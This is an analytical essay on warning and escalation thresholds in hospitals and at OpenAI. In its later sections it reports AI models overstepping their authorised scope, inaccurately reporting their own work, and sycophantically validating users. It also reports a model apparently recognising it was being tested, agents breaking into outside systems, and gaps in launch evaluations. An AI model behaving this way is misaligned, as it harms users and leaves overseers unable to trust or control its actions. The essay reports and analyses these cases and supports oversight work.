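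Hillman and colleagues found that cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell from the baseline period across the two groups of hospitals combined. Anyone studying only the hospitals with new teams could easily have credited the teams with an improvement that was happening anyway. Most of the research on rapid response teams is open to this error. *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care* describes mainly before-and-after studies. In one of them, unexpected deaths fell from 3.77 to 2.05 per 1,000 admissions, but others found no benefit or worse results.

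Reviewers have reached different conclusions depending on which studies they included. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* describes an early review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, which included only two trials, both randomised, and called the evidence inconclusive. One was MERIT, and in the other a nurse-led outreach service reduced deaths in hospital. Maharaj and colleagues pooled 29 studies in 2015, most of them not randomised, and found 13% lower hospital mortality and 35% fewer cardiac arrests among adults. Cochrane's 2021 update relied on four randomised trials and concluded, with low confidence, that early warning scores and response teams may make little or no difference to deaths. Cardiac arrests can fall without more people surviving, because teams often help decide that a dying patient should not be resuscitated,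 and many studies then don't count that patient's death as an arrest.

### Why staff do not call

Not knowing the rules explains only some of the missing calls. Shearer and colleagues (2012) checked patients at several hospitals in one Australian health service and found that about 4% had readings that met the calling criteria. Of these patients, 42% did not receive the required response. Yet 69% of the staff looking after them knew that the patient met the criteria, and 76% were quite or very concerned. In interviews with 91 staff, the reasons for not calling were mainly social and cultural.

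Respect for the usual order of command seems to be one reason nurses don't call the emergency team directly. Jones and colleagues (2006) surveyed 351 nurses at an Australian teaching hospital. Almost all thought the team helped with sick patients, but 72% would call the covering doctor first, even though the hospital's protocol told them to call the team directly. Calling the doctor first adds a step, and the doctor may be slow to arrive. Only 2% held back calls because they feared criticism of their own care, while 10% feared being told that the patient was not sick enough. People may understate such fears in a survey, but the habit of calling the doctor first looks like the larger obstacle at that hospital.

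In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues tested obedience to doctors more directly. They had an unknown doctor telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. All but one were on the way to giving it when an observer stopped them. Rank and Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew and let them consult colleagues, and 16 of 18 did not go through with the order. Nurses evidently do not always defer to doctors, and they are more likely to question an order when they know enough to see the danger and have someone to ask. But refusing an order is easier to justify than calling in outsiders to a colleague's patient.

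### Edmondson's medication errors

Amy Edmondson, now a professor at Harvard Business School, studied medication errors in eight hospital units in the early 1990s. Investigators collected error reports and reviewed patients' records for six months, and staff completed a survey about their manager and how well they worked together. The units with better ratings had more recorded errors, although Edmondson had expected well-led teams to make fewer mistakes. The highest recorded error rate was about ten times the lowest.

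Edmondson suspected that staff in the better-led units were more willing to admit mistakes. A researcher who did not know the error rates or survey results then observed the units and interviewed their staff. He ranked the units by how openly staff discussed errors, and his ranking closely matched the number of errors recorded in each. Edmondson published the study in 1996 as *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She had only eight units and could not count unrecorded errors, so she could not show that the better-led units made fewer mistakes, but she did show that a count of reported errors can be misleading.

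A unit that reports fewer errors may be making more of them. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 75% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20%. The first sends in 15 reports and the second 8. A hospital that rewarded low numbers of reports would reward the more dangerous unit and give the other a reason to report less. Likewise, a rise in reports after a hospital opens a new helpline may mean that staff are reporting a larger share of problems, which would be good news. Checking this requires looking for problems whether or not anyone reported them, as the MERIT study did when it compared calls with the records of patients who met the criteria for a call.

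### Alarm fatigue

Bedside monitors raise the alarm automatically, so nobody needs the courage to speak up. But in intensive care they sound so often that hospitals worry about alarm fatigue, a form of the cry-wolf effect. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of 2,558,760 alarms from the monitors of 461 adults in intensive care over 31 days. Most appeared only on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. That is about one every eight minutes at each bed.

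Nurses on the research team checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the stored recordings and found that 89% were false. Even true alarms seldom required action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites even higher alarm counts at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, with an average of 350 per bed per day, and 771 in one of its intensive care units.

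Some of the noise in Drew's study was avoidable. Staff had left unsuitable settings in place, and some patients with a long-standing irregular heartbeat set off the same alarm repeatedly. Monitors also misread weak signals from some chest wires when others gave a clear signal. Using the clear signal would improve d′, whereas making the alarms less sensitive would only move the threshold. Manufacturers deliberately accept many false alarms in their settings, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*. They have an obvious incentive, since a missed heart rhythm could be blamed on the machine, while nurses put up with the noise. The paper adds that nobody has established how strongly the number of alarms affects alarm fatigue, or agreed how to measure it. Drew and colleagues counted alarms rather than responses, so their figures show the burden on staff but not how many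 real emergencies staff missed.

### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills, aged 13, injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle and died in 2021 after developing sepsis at King's College Hospital in London. Her parents, Merope Mills and Paul Laity, had raised concerns several times as she got worse. In 2022 a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents then campaigned for families to be able to seek help from outside the team treating the patient.

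Under Martha's Rule, patients, families and staff can request an urgent review by a clinician from a different team if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. As in parallel review, one team can no longer stop a warning by dismissing it. Staff must also ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026) explains that callers don't have to prove anything is wrong, but that the rule doesn't entitle them to a particular treatment or a general second opinion.

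NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) breaks down the calls from September 2024 to March 2026 by who made them.

| Caller | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Families and carers | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Staff were right more often, at least by this measure, which could reflect better judgement or a stricter threshold for calling. Their use of the line suggests that the ordinary route had failed them. Martha's parents, quoted by Luck (2026) in *More than 500 lives may have been saved by Martha's Rule*, see the staff calls as clear evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to being challenged affect care every day. Some calls that were not about deterioration were still useful, as over a third of them concerned other clinical problems, such as late tests or medicines.

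By July 2026 the total had reached 19,177 calls, including a record 1,678 that month, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand 'life-saving' Martha's Rule to all A&Es* (2026). Penningtons Manches Cooper report that 5,660 of these calls were about acute deterioration, 749 led to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care, and 2,683 led to another change in treatment. These 3,432 transfers and treatment changes amount to 18% of all calls and 61% of those about deterioration. Comparing these totals with the March figures implies that about 23% of calls from April to July concerned deterioration, down from 32% before. People may have lowered their threshold for calling.

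NHS England also compared calls with early warning scores. From June 2025 to March 2026, there were 2,255 calls about deterioration for which staff had already recorded a score. In 81% of them, the score would not have triggered escalation, and 69% of those calls still led to a transfer or another change in treatment. This is good evidence that families notice things that vital signs leave out. But the 81% is not the share of deteriorating patients that the scores miss, because a patient with a high score should already be getting an urgent review, which gives the family less reason to call. NHS England advises caution and did not collect the data to compare the two methods.

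The counts also don't show how many patients would have received the same treatment anyway, perhaps an hour later, if nobody had called. The headline on Luck's article is based on 534 calls up to February 2026 that led to interventions such as a transfer to a specialist ward. A transfer may save a life, but some of these patients would have survived without it, and others may have died despite it. The counts also leave out patients who deteriorated without anyone calling, and the work that reviewers put aside to answer calls. Even if deaths fell as calls rose, the cause could be unrelated, since deaths also fell in the MERIT hospitals that had no new team.

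Some people may not call because they have never heard of the rule. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that 32% of the 2,047 people surveyed in September 2025 knew of it, and that those with more education were four times as likely to. Researchers studying three hospitals found barriers for isolated patients, people with cognitive impairments and those who struggle with English, and a patient who is both alone and confused depends on the staff to call.

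The National Institute for Health and Care Research is funding a larger evaluation of outcomes, staffing and costs. A phased introduction can provide a proper comparison if researchers randomise the order, as they did ward by ward in the trial in which outreach reduced deaths. Hospitals have until March 2028 to extend Martha's Rule to emergency departments, so researchers could still randomise the order for some of those departments.

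## OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update, 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, because its measurements looked good, even though some of OpenAI's testers thought it behaved oddly. Within days OpenAI had to withdraw it for sycophancy, which means flattering people and agreeing with them whether or not they are right. OpenAI had no rule for ChatGPT updates like Martha's Rule, under which a relative's worry can bring a second team to a patient whose vital signs look fine. OpenAI estimated at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

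### The checks before launch

To update a model, OpenAI has it write answers to many prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and trains the model to give high-scoring answers more often. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI said the GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

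The update went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared sets of questions | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it | Some testers thought it slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
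| Small user trials (A/B tests) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it |

OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It also tested for deception and hallucination (making things up), but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though avoiding it was part of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave.

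According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and the testers who had doubts were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Some said only that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Like Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, they had no figures to support their unease. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their doubts alone, but launched it because the trial users had liked it. The company later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

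### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other answers were more worrying. Georgetown Law describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

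By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that all users had the earlier version by late Tuesday.

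OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. OpenAI added that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

### Unease against good results

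A good test result is evidence of safety only if a faulty model would have been less likely to get it. If a flattering model is as likely to pass a maths test as any other model, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 for flattery and gives no evidence about whether the model has that fault.

The update may even have done well in user trials because it was flattering. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, a rival AI company, in which AI models of human preferences often scored convincing sycophantic answers above accurate ones. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up clicks both to train the update and to judge it, so a model that had learned to win users' approval was likely to do well in a trial that measured it.

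Suppose, for illustration, that one update in 20 is seriously too flattering, and that the evidence has these probabilities:

| Evidence | If the update is too flattering | If it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good offline evaluations | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Users like it in trials | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| Some expert testers are uneasy | 60% | 20% | 3 |

If the three pieces of evidence are independent within each column, their ratios multiply to 4. This raises the odds of a fault from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%. Under the threshold rule, OpenAI should hold the update back if releasing a flattering model is more than about five times as bad as delaying a good one. That seems likely, given 500 million weekly users and a delay of a few weeks.

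Someone who mistook the good results for evidence against flattery, and thought them ten times as likely for a sound update as for a flattering one, would put the chance of a fault at only 1.6% after hearing from the same uneasy testers. Delaying the release would then be justified only if releasing a flattering model were more than 60 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and user trials overrule the vibe checks. The calculation supports him on flattery, though the evaluations were still good evidence about maths and coding, which they did measure.

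Testers' unease may not deserve much weight. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that AI developers often produce models that feel odd, and that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with them. Many programmers disliked the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 3.7, for instance, but its faults were minor. OpenAI probably had hundreds of measurements to consider, and he thinks engineers naturally trust those over a gut feeling. If testers were uneasy about half of all harmless updates instead of a fifth, the chance of a fault in the example would fall to about 8%, and missing a fault would have to be 12 times as bad as delaying the update to justify the delay.

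Even with the original figures, blocking every update that made testers uneasy would produce many false alarms. Out of 100 updates, it would stop 3 of the 5 flattering ones and 19 of the 95 others. But OpenAI could have responded without cancelling the launch, by asking the testers what bothered them and building a test for it. If that test caught 90% of flattering updates and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, a flag would have raised the 17% estimate to 65%, and a pass would have lowered it to 2%. With this kind of graded escalation, the testers' vague worry would have needed to justify only a short delay.

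### What staff knew

Later reporting casts doubt on how vague the worry was. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update and chose a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores for user trials. The winner, which staff called HH, made users more likely to come back each day. By then, this return rate had become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

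The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged the problem. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion took place outside the formal hands-on testing, but then the launch process failed to collect an existing warning.

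The difference matters because testers are much less likely to make a specific complaint about a harmless update. If they complained of flattery in 60% of flattering updates but only 3% of others, the likelihood ratio for their warning would be 20 instead of 3, and the chance of a fault in the example would rise to about 58%. OpenAI should then have waited even if it considered an unnecessary delay as bad as releasing a flattering model. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the release and what internal documents showed about the risks the company knew of.

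In OpenAI's defence, it corrected the mistake quickly. Lambert estimates that the episode lasted about three and a half days. He thinks the company responded very well and praises its detailed public explanation. A launch that is easy to reverse justifies a higher threshold for blocking it, since a missed problem does less harm if it lasts only a few days.

However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI rolled back to, called GG and dating from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. The company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. He asked colleagues to look into the emails, but the company was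 not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases suggest that the problem lasted much longer than the rollback implies, but they don't measure the harm done by HH, which was available for only a few days, or show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with a less flattering model in August 2025, users protested and the company restored access for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026, after officials had said in internal meetings that its potential for harm was difficult to contain, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

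### The promise to block on qualitative signals

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials and other metrics looked good. This was the most important change, because under it OpenAI could have blocked the April update over its testers' unease.

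OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, improve its offline evaluations and user trials, and give spot checks more weight in the final decision. For some updates it planned an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try the model and comment on it before launch. It said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback.

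OpenAI's promise did not specify how many testers had to object, how sure they had to be, or who would decide if managers disagreed with the testers. Without a threshold, nobody can check whether a manager gave a tester's unease enough weight, in the way that a hospital can check whether a nurse called for help at a score of 7. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

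### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI did hold back a model because of its behaviour: GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It had also become less likely to slacken when a task became difficult, and according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

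Like the GPT-4o update, GPT-6.1 Astra improved in one way and became worse in another, but this time OpenAI had tests for what had become worse. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published weeks earlier, already had separate sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users.

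OpenAI therefore seems to have kept part of its promise. In early 2025 it mostly used its deception tests to track progress, and by September 2026 poor results on such tests could stop a major launch. But the decision to block GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence about the harder part of the promise, which concerns launches where people are uneasy but the metrics look good, because Astra's metrics were bad. Missing a problem had also become more dangerous, since OpenAI's agents had broken into several outside organisations' systems that summer. These reasons alone could have justified blocking the model, even if managers gave testers' impressions no more weight than before.

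OpenAI's newer tests can also miss problems. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases on a new evaluation, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites this finding and notes that the model often appeared to know it was in a simulation. He credits OpenAI for holding back the model's successor, but objects that a company with strong financial reasons to release a model should not be the one to decide.

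OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, which described the new models as more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short, so a weakness there does not automatically block a launch, and someone still has to judge how much weakness is acceptable. Outsiders would need a record of the objections staff raised before each launch, including the launches that went ahead, to find out whether testers' unease now counts in that judgement.

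## OpenAI's decision not to alert police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, 2025 to 2026

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Eight months earlier OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT for describing gun violence. Some of its staff wanted to tell the police, but its leaders decided not to. The warning concerned a user's conduct rather than a model's, but it went through the company's full chain of escalation, up to its leaders.

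### From the flag to the ban

The user described violent scenarios to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. An automated system flagged the conversations, and human reviewers had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some of them urged senior managers to contact the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that it met the company's standard for a referral, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. The managers agreed with the doubters, and OpenAI banned the account without alerting the police.

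Banning a user without alerting police does not pass the warning on, and it closes the account where a clearer signal might have appeared. The attacker moved to a second account after her ban. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had a system for spotting banned users who return, but found the second account only after the attacker's name became public. Evidence was accumulating in OpenAI's records without anyone there assessing it, as she kept discussing firearms and violence with ChatGPT until February, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on her chat history.

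OpenAI was also slow to come forward after the attack. Castanet's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented 'horrific' Tumbler Ridge* reports a timeline that the province's premier, David Eby, gave reporters. Company representatives met provincial officials about other business on the day of the shooting, and again the next day, a couple of hours after police named the attacker. They mentioned no concerns at either meeting, though they may not have known about the account. On 12 February OpenAI asked Eby's office how to reach the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

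### "Credible and imminent" as a threshold

In June 2025, a case had to show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" to justify a referral. A danger that is likely but months away fails this test because it is not imminent. This user attacked eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have applied the test correctly and still missed a real danger. Like Paté-Cornell's late smoke alarm, a test of imminence leaves little time to act. The problem is worse when the company has just banned the user, because it expects to see nothing more from her that could show the danger becoming imminent.

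O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence with ChatGPT. This suggests that the older criteria relied heavily on those three details. Requiring all three works like a chain of three reviewers. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of people planning an attack and 5% of harmless users who write about violence mention any given detail, and that the details are independent. Requiring all three would flag 22% of the planners and 1 in 8,000 of the harmless users. Requiring at least two would flag 65% of the planners and about 1 in 140 of the harmless users.

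The rule also gives too much weight to a user's silence about timing. With the same figures, that silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.42 (40% divided by 95%), so it should cut the odds of danger by a little more than half, but a reviewer who treats timing as essential cuts them to zero. People have little reason to tell a chatbot when they intend to act, and someone in the early stages may not have chosen a date.

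Details that a user does give can also mislead. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* quotes Mother Jones reporting that the banned account had discussed an attack on a real shopping mall. If so, the reviewers had a possible target, but the shooter later attacked a different place.

### The revised criteria

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. Besides the more flexible criteria, she described help from mental health and behavioural experts in assessing difficult cases. She said OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated flags. She also said that under the new protocol, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 to police.

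That statement is weaker evidence than it seems. Everyone who reassessed the account knew what its owner had done, so hindsight bias of the kind Fischhoff measured may have affected their judgement. A fairer test would mix the June file with similar files from users who did nothing violent, and give them all to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. It would also help separate the effects of the two main changes, since flexible criteria lower the threshold while expert advice might improve sensitivity.

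OpenAI had begun consulting experts several months before the letter, and so before the attack. O'Leary did not say when the new criteria took effect or whether staff had applied them to accounts they had already banned. The lower threshold would affect old cases only if someone reopened them. According to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI had reviewed past cases by September.

OpenAI's April post, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), describes the revised escalation process. Automated systems flag an account, and trained reviewers read the conversation in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation that rates the risk by "structured criteria", which the post does not list. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk. The wording of this test is almost unchanged, so the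 difference is in how much evidence OpenAI needs to consider it met.

OpenAI has also added steps short of calling the police. Since July 2026 it has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, and that it might pause the accounts of users who keep returning to the subject. These steps are closer to graded escalation, but pausing an account does not alert anyone outside the company.

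### Other disputed cases

In the summer of 2025, staff from OpenAI's investigations, operations, policy and legal teams went through about ten cases to settle their criteria for referring cases to police, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal account. OpenAI was then referring about 15 to 30 cases a year, and its investigators wanted to refer far more. The legal team argued for users' privacy, reportedly echoing Sam Altman, the chief executive. The company also said that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

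In one of the cases, OpenAI had told police about a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a shooting. Staff also debated a teenager in Texas who had role-played attacks on his own school and uploaded a map of it. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. The leaders also decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge user, who went on to carry out the shooting. Written fantasies may be poor evidence of who will act, in which case no reporting threshold would have sorted these cases well.

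Police might have judged such cases better than OpenAI, because they had other evidence. Officers had visited the Tumbler Ridge attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms, Financial Express reports. Neither OpenAI nor the police knew about both the visits and the chats, just as nobody had both the Army and Navy warnings at Pearl Harbor. If the chats alone had implied a 1% chance of an attack, and a future attacker was ten times as likely to have such a police history as anyone else with similar chats, the combined evidence would have implied about 9%. This is a good reason for a company to refer cases to police even when its own evidence looks weak. But earlier police interventions had not prevented the attack, so a referral might not have either.

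### From about 20 referrals a year to 200 a quarter

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company's post, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for any earlier quarter. At that pace OpenAI would make at least 800 referrals a year, 27 to 53 times the earlier number. Looser criteria probably explain much of the rise, but growth in users, more sensitive automated flags or a different way of counting could also have contributed.

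A base-rate calculation gives a rough idea of what such a change might do. ChatGPT had at least 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to the Cyberbullying Research Center. The calculation assumes that each year 100,000 users write about violence in a way that leads to human review, that 20 of them will go on to attempt a serious attack, and that reviewers have a d′ of 2. All three figures are guesses. The last column assumes that expert advice raises d′ to 2.5.

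| | Old rate | New rate | New rate, better sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals a year | 21 | 800 | 800 |
| Future attackers referred, of 20 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 10.7 |
| Other people referred | 20 | 793 | 789 |
| Predictive value | 6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Chance that the weakest referral is real | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The old threshold would make sense only if missing a future attacker were about 30 times as bad as sending the police to someone harmless. That ratio is hard to defend when a single attacker may kill several people. With a d′ of 2, the new threshold makes sense if a miss is about 300 times as bad. Both ratios assume that a referral always prevents the attack. If police stopped only one in four of the attackers referred to them, the ratios would be about 120 and 1,200.

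With these figures, the lower threshold looks right, even though more than 99% of the people referred would never have attacked anyone and 13 of the 20 attackers would still go unreported. The result depends heavily on the base rate. If only 2 of the 100,000 users were future attackers, a miss would have to be about 3,000 times as bad as a false referral to justify 800 referrals a year, even if the police prevented every attack they heard about.

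### The privacy objection

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposes a law that would lower the threshold for reporting users to police. He argues that requiring companies to report what users write in private would encourage closer monitoring, and that low standards would expose people to police investigations "or worse". He also expects that the requirement would have to cover texts, emails and stored documents, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write. He thinks OpenAI should be judged by whether it followed its process, not by hindsight. That is a fair way to judge the reviewers, but it leaves open whether the threshold they followed was reasonable.

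Police can also handle only so many reports. A YouTube executive told Britain's Southport Inquiry, which is examining how the authorities and technology companies deal with people fixated on violence, that officers would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removed (LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*). Eight hundred referrals a year across many countries is far fewer than that. But each one could take hours of police work, and repeated false reports could lead officers to take later ones less seriously.

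A lower threshold could also deter people from seeking help. OpenAI's referral policy concerns harm to others, but a frightened user who wants to talk about suicide may not know that. More than 1.2 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, according to October 2025 figures from OpenAI cited by the Cyberbullying Research Center. If fear of the police led even 1% of them to stop, more than 12,000 people a week would go without that conversation, far more than the number of referrals. The harm would depend on what ChatGPT would have told them, and its answers during the GPT-4o episode were sometimes dangerous.

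A referral policy may also deter people planning violence, but only from using a service that monitors them. Adam Hadley, who runs the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, told the Southport Inquiry that users can download some AI models, remove their safeguards and question them without restriction, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. If a well-publicised referral policy drives the most careful attackers to such models, a smaller share of the remaining users will be planning violence, so a larger share of referrals will be false.

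*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a case in Florida in which automated software flagged a woman's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude about attacking a sheriff's office. An employee read them, the company judged the threat credible and told the police, and officers arrested her. OpenAI's referral process has similar steps. But the woman had allegedly named a target, which would also have counted under OpenAI's older criteria, so the case is not evidence that Anthropic's threshold is lower. The arrest does not prove that she would have attacked anyone, because she is charged with making a written threat, and the threat itself is the crime. The sheriff said that she had used Claude like a diary, and she apparently did not know that anyone could read her conversations.

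### Lawsuits and the Canadian review

Canadian privacy law allows companies to tell the authorities about a risk of significant harm but does not require them to (Global News, *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*). The courts may now create such a requirement. Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, with claims including negligence and wrongful death. On 21 September 2026 British Columbia and the local school board sued the company and Altman in California. Their case centres on a duty to warn the police, which no court has ever applied to an AI company (Sharma (2026), *B.C. sues OpenAI*). In November OpenAI told the federal court hearing the shooting suits that it should not have the same duty as psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field (2026), *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In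 Canadian Shooting Suits*).

These lawsuits seek damages for missed threats, and nobody in them represents families that the police visited because of a false alarm. A company that fears such lawsuits therefore has the same incentive to over-warn as McClelland's terrorism analysts. If OpenAI loses, its threshold for alerting the police may end up lower than the harms to the public would justify.

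Public oversight has moved slowly. On 10 April, Solomon announced that the Canadian AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report (CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026)). On 30 April, he said the institute was still working out what it would get, and he called OpenAI's enforcement threshold a "black box" (Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*). The review was still under way in late September. British Columbia's attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026)). The RCMP, which is running the criminal investigation, said that every company it had asked for information had complied. A coroner's inquest is also due, according to Western Standard's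 *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI*.

### The numbers still missing

Geist wants the law to require companies to publish their escalation standards and the number of disclosures they make to police each year. Those numbers alone would not be enough to judge OpenAI's new threshold.

| Figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Accounts that the automated systems flag | How much the first filter lets through |
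| Flags that reviewers dismiss, end with a ban or investigate further | Where the chain stops most cases |
| Referrals, by country and type of threat | How far the threshold has moved |
| What the police found after each referral | The predictive value, and how many harmless people had contact with the police |
| Attackers whose accounts OpenAI had flagged but not referred, or never flagged | The misses, and which step was responsible |

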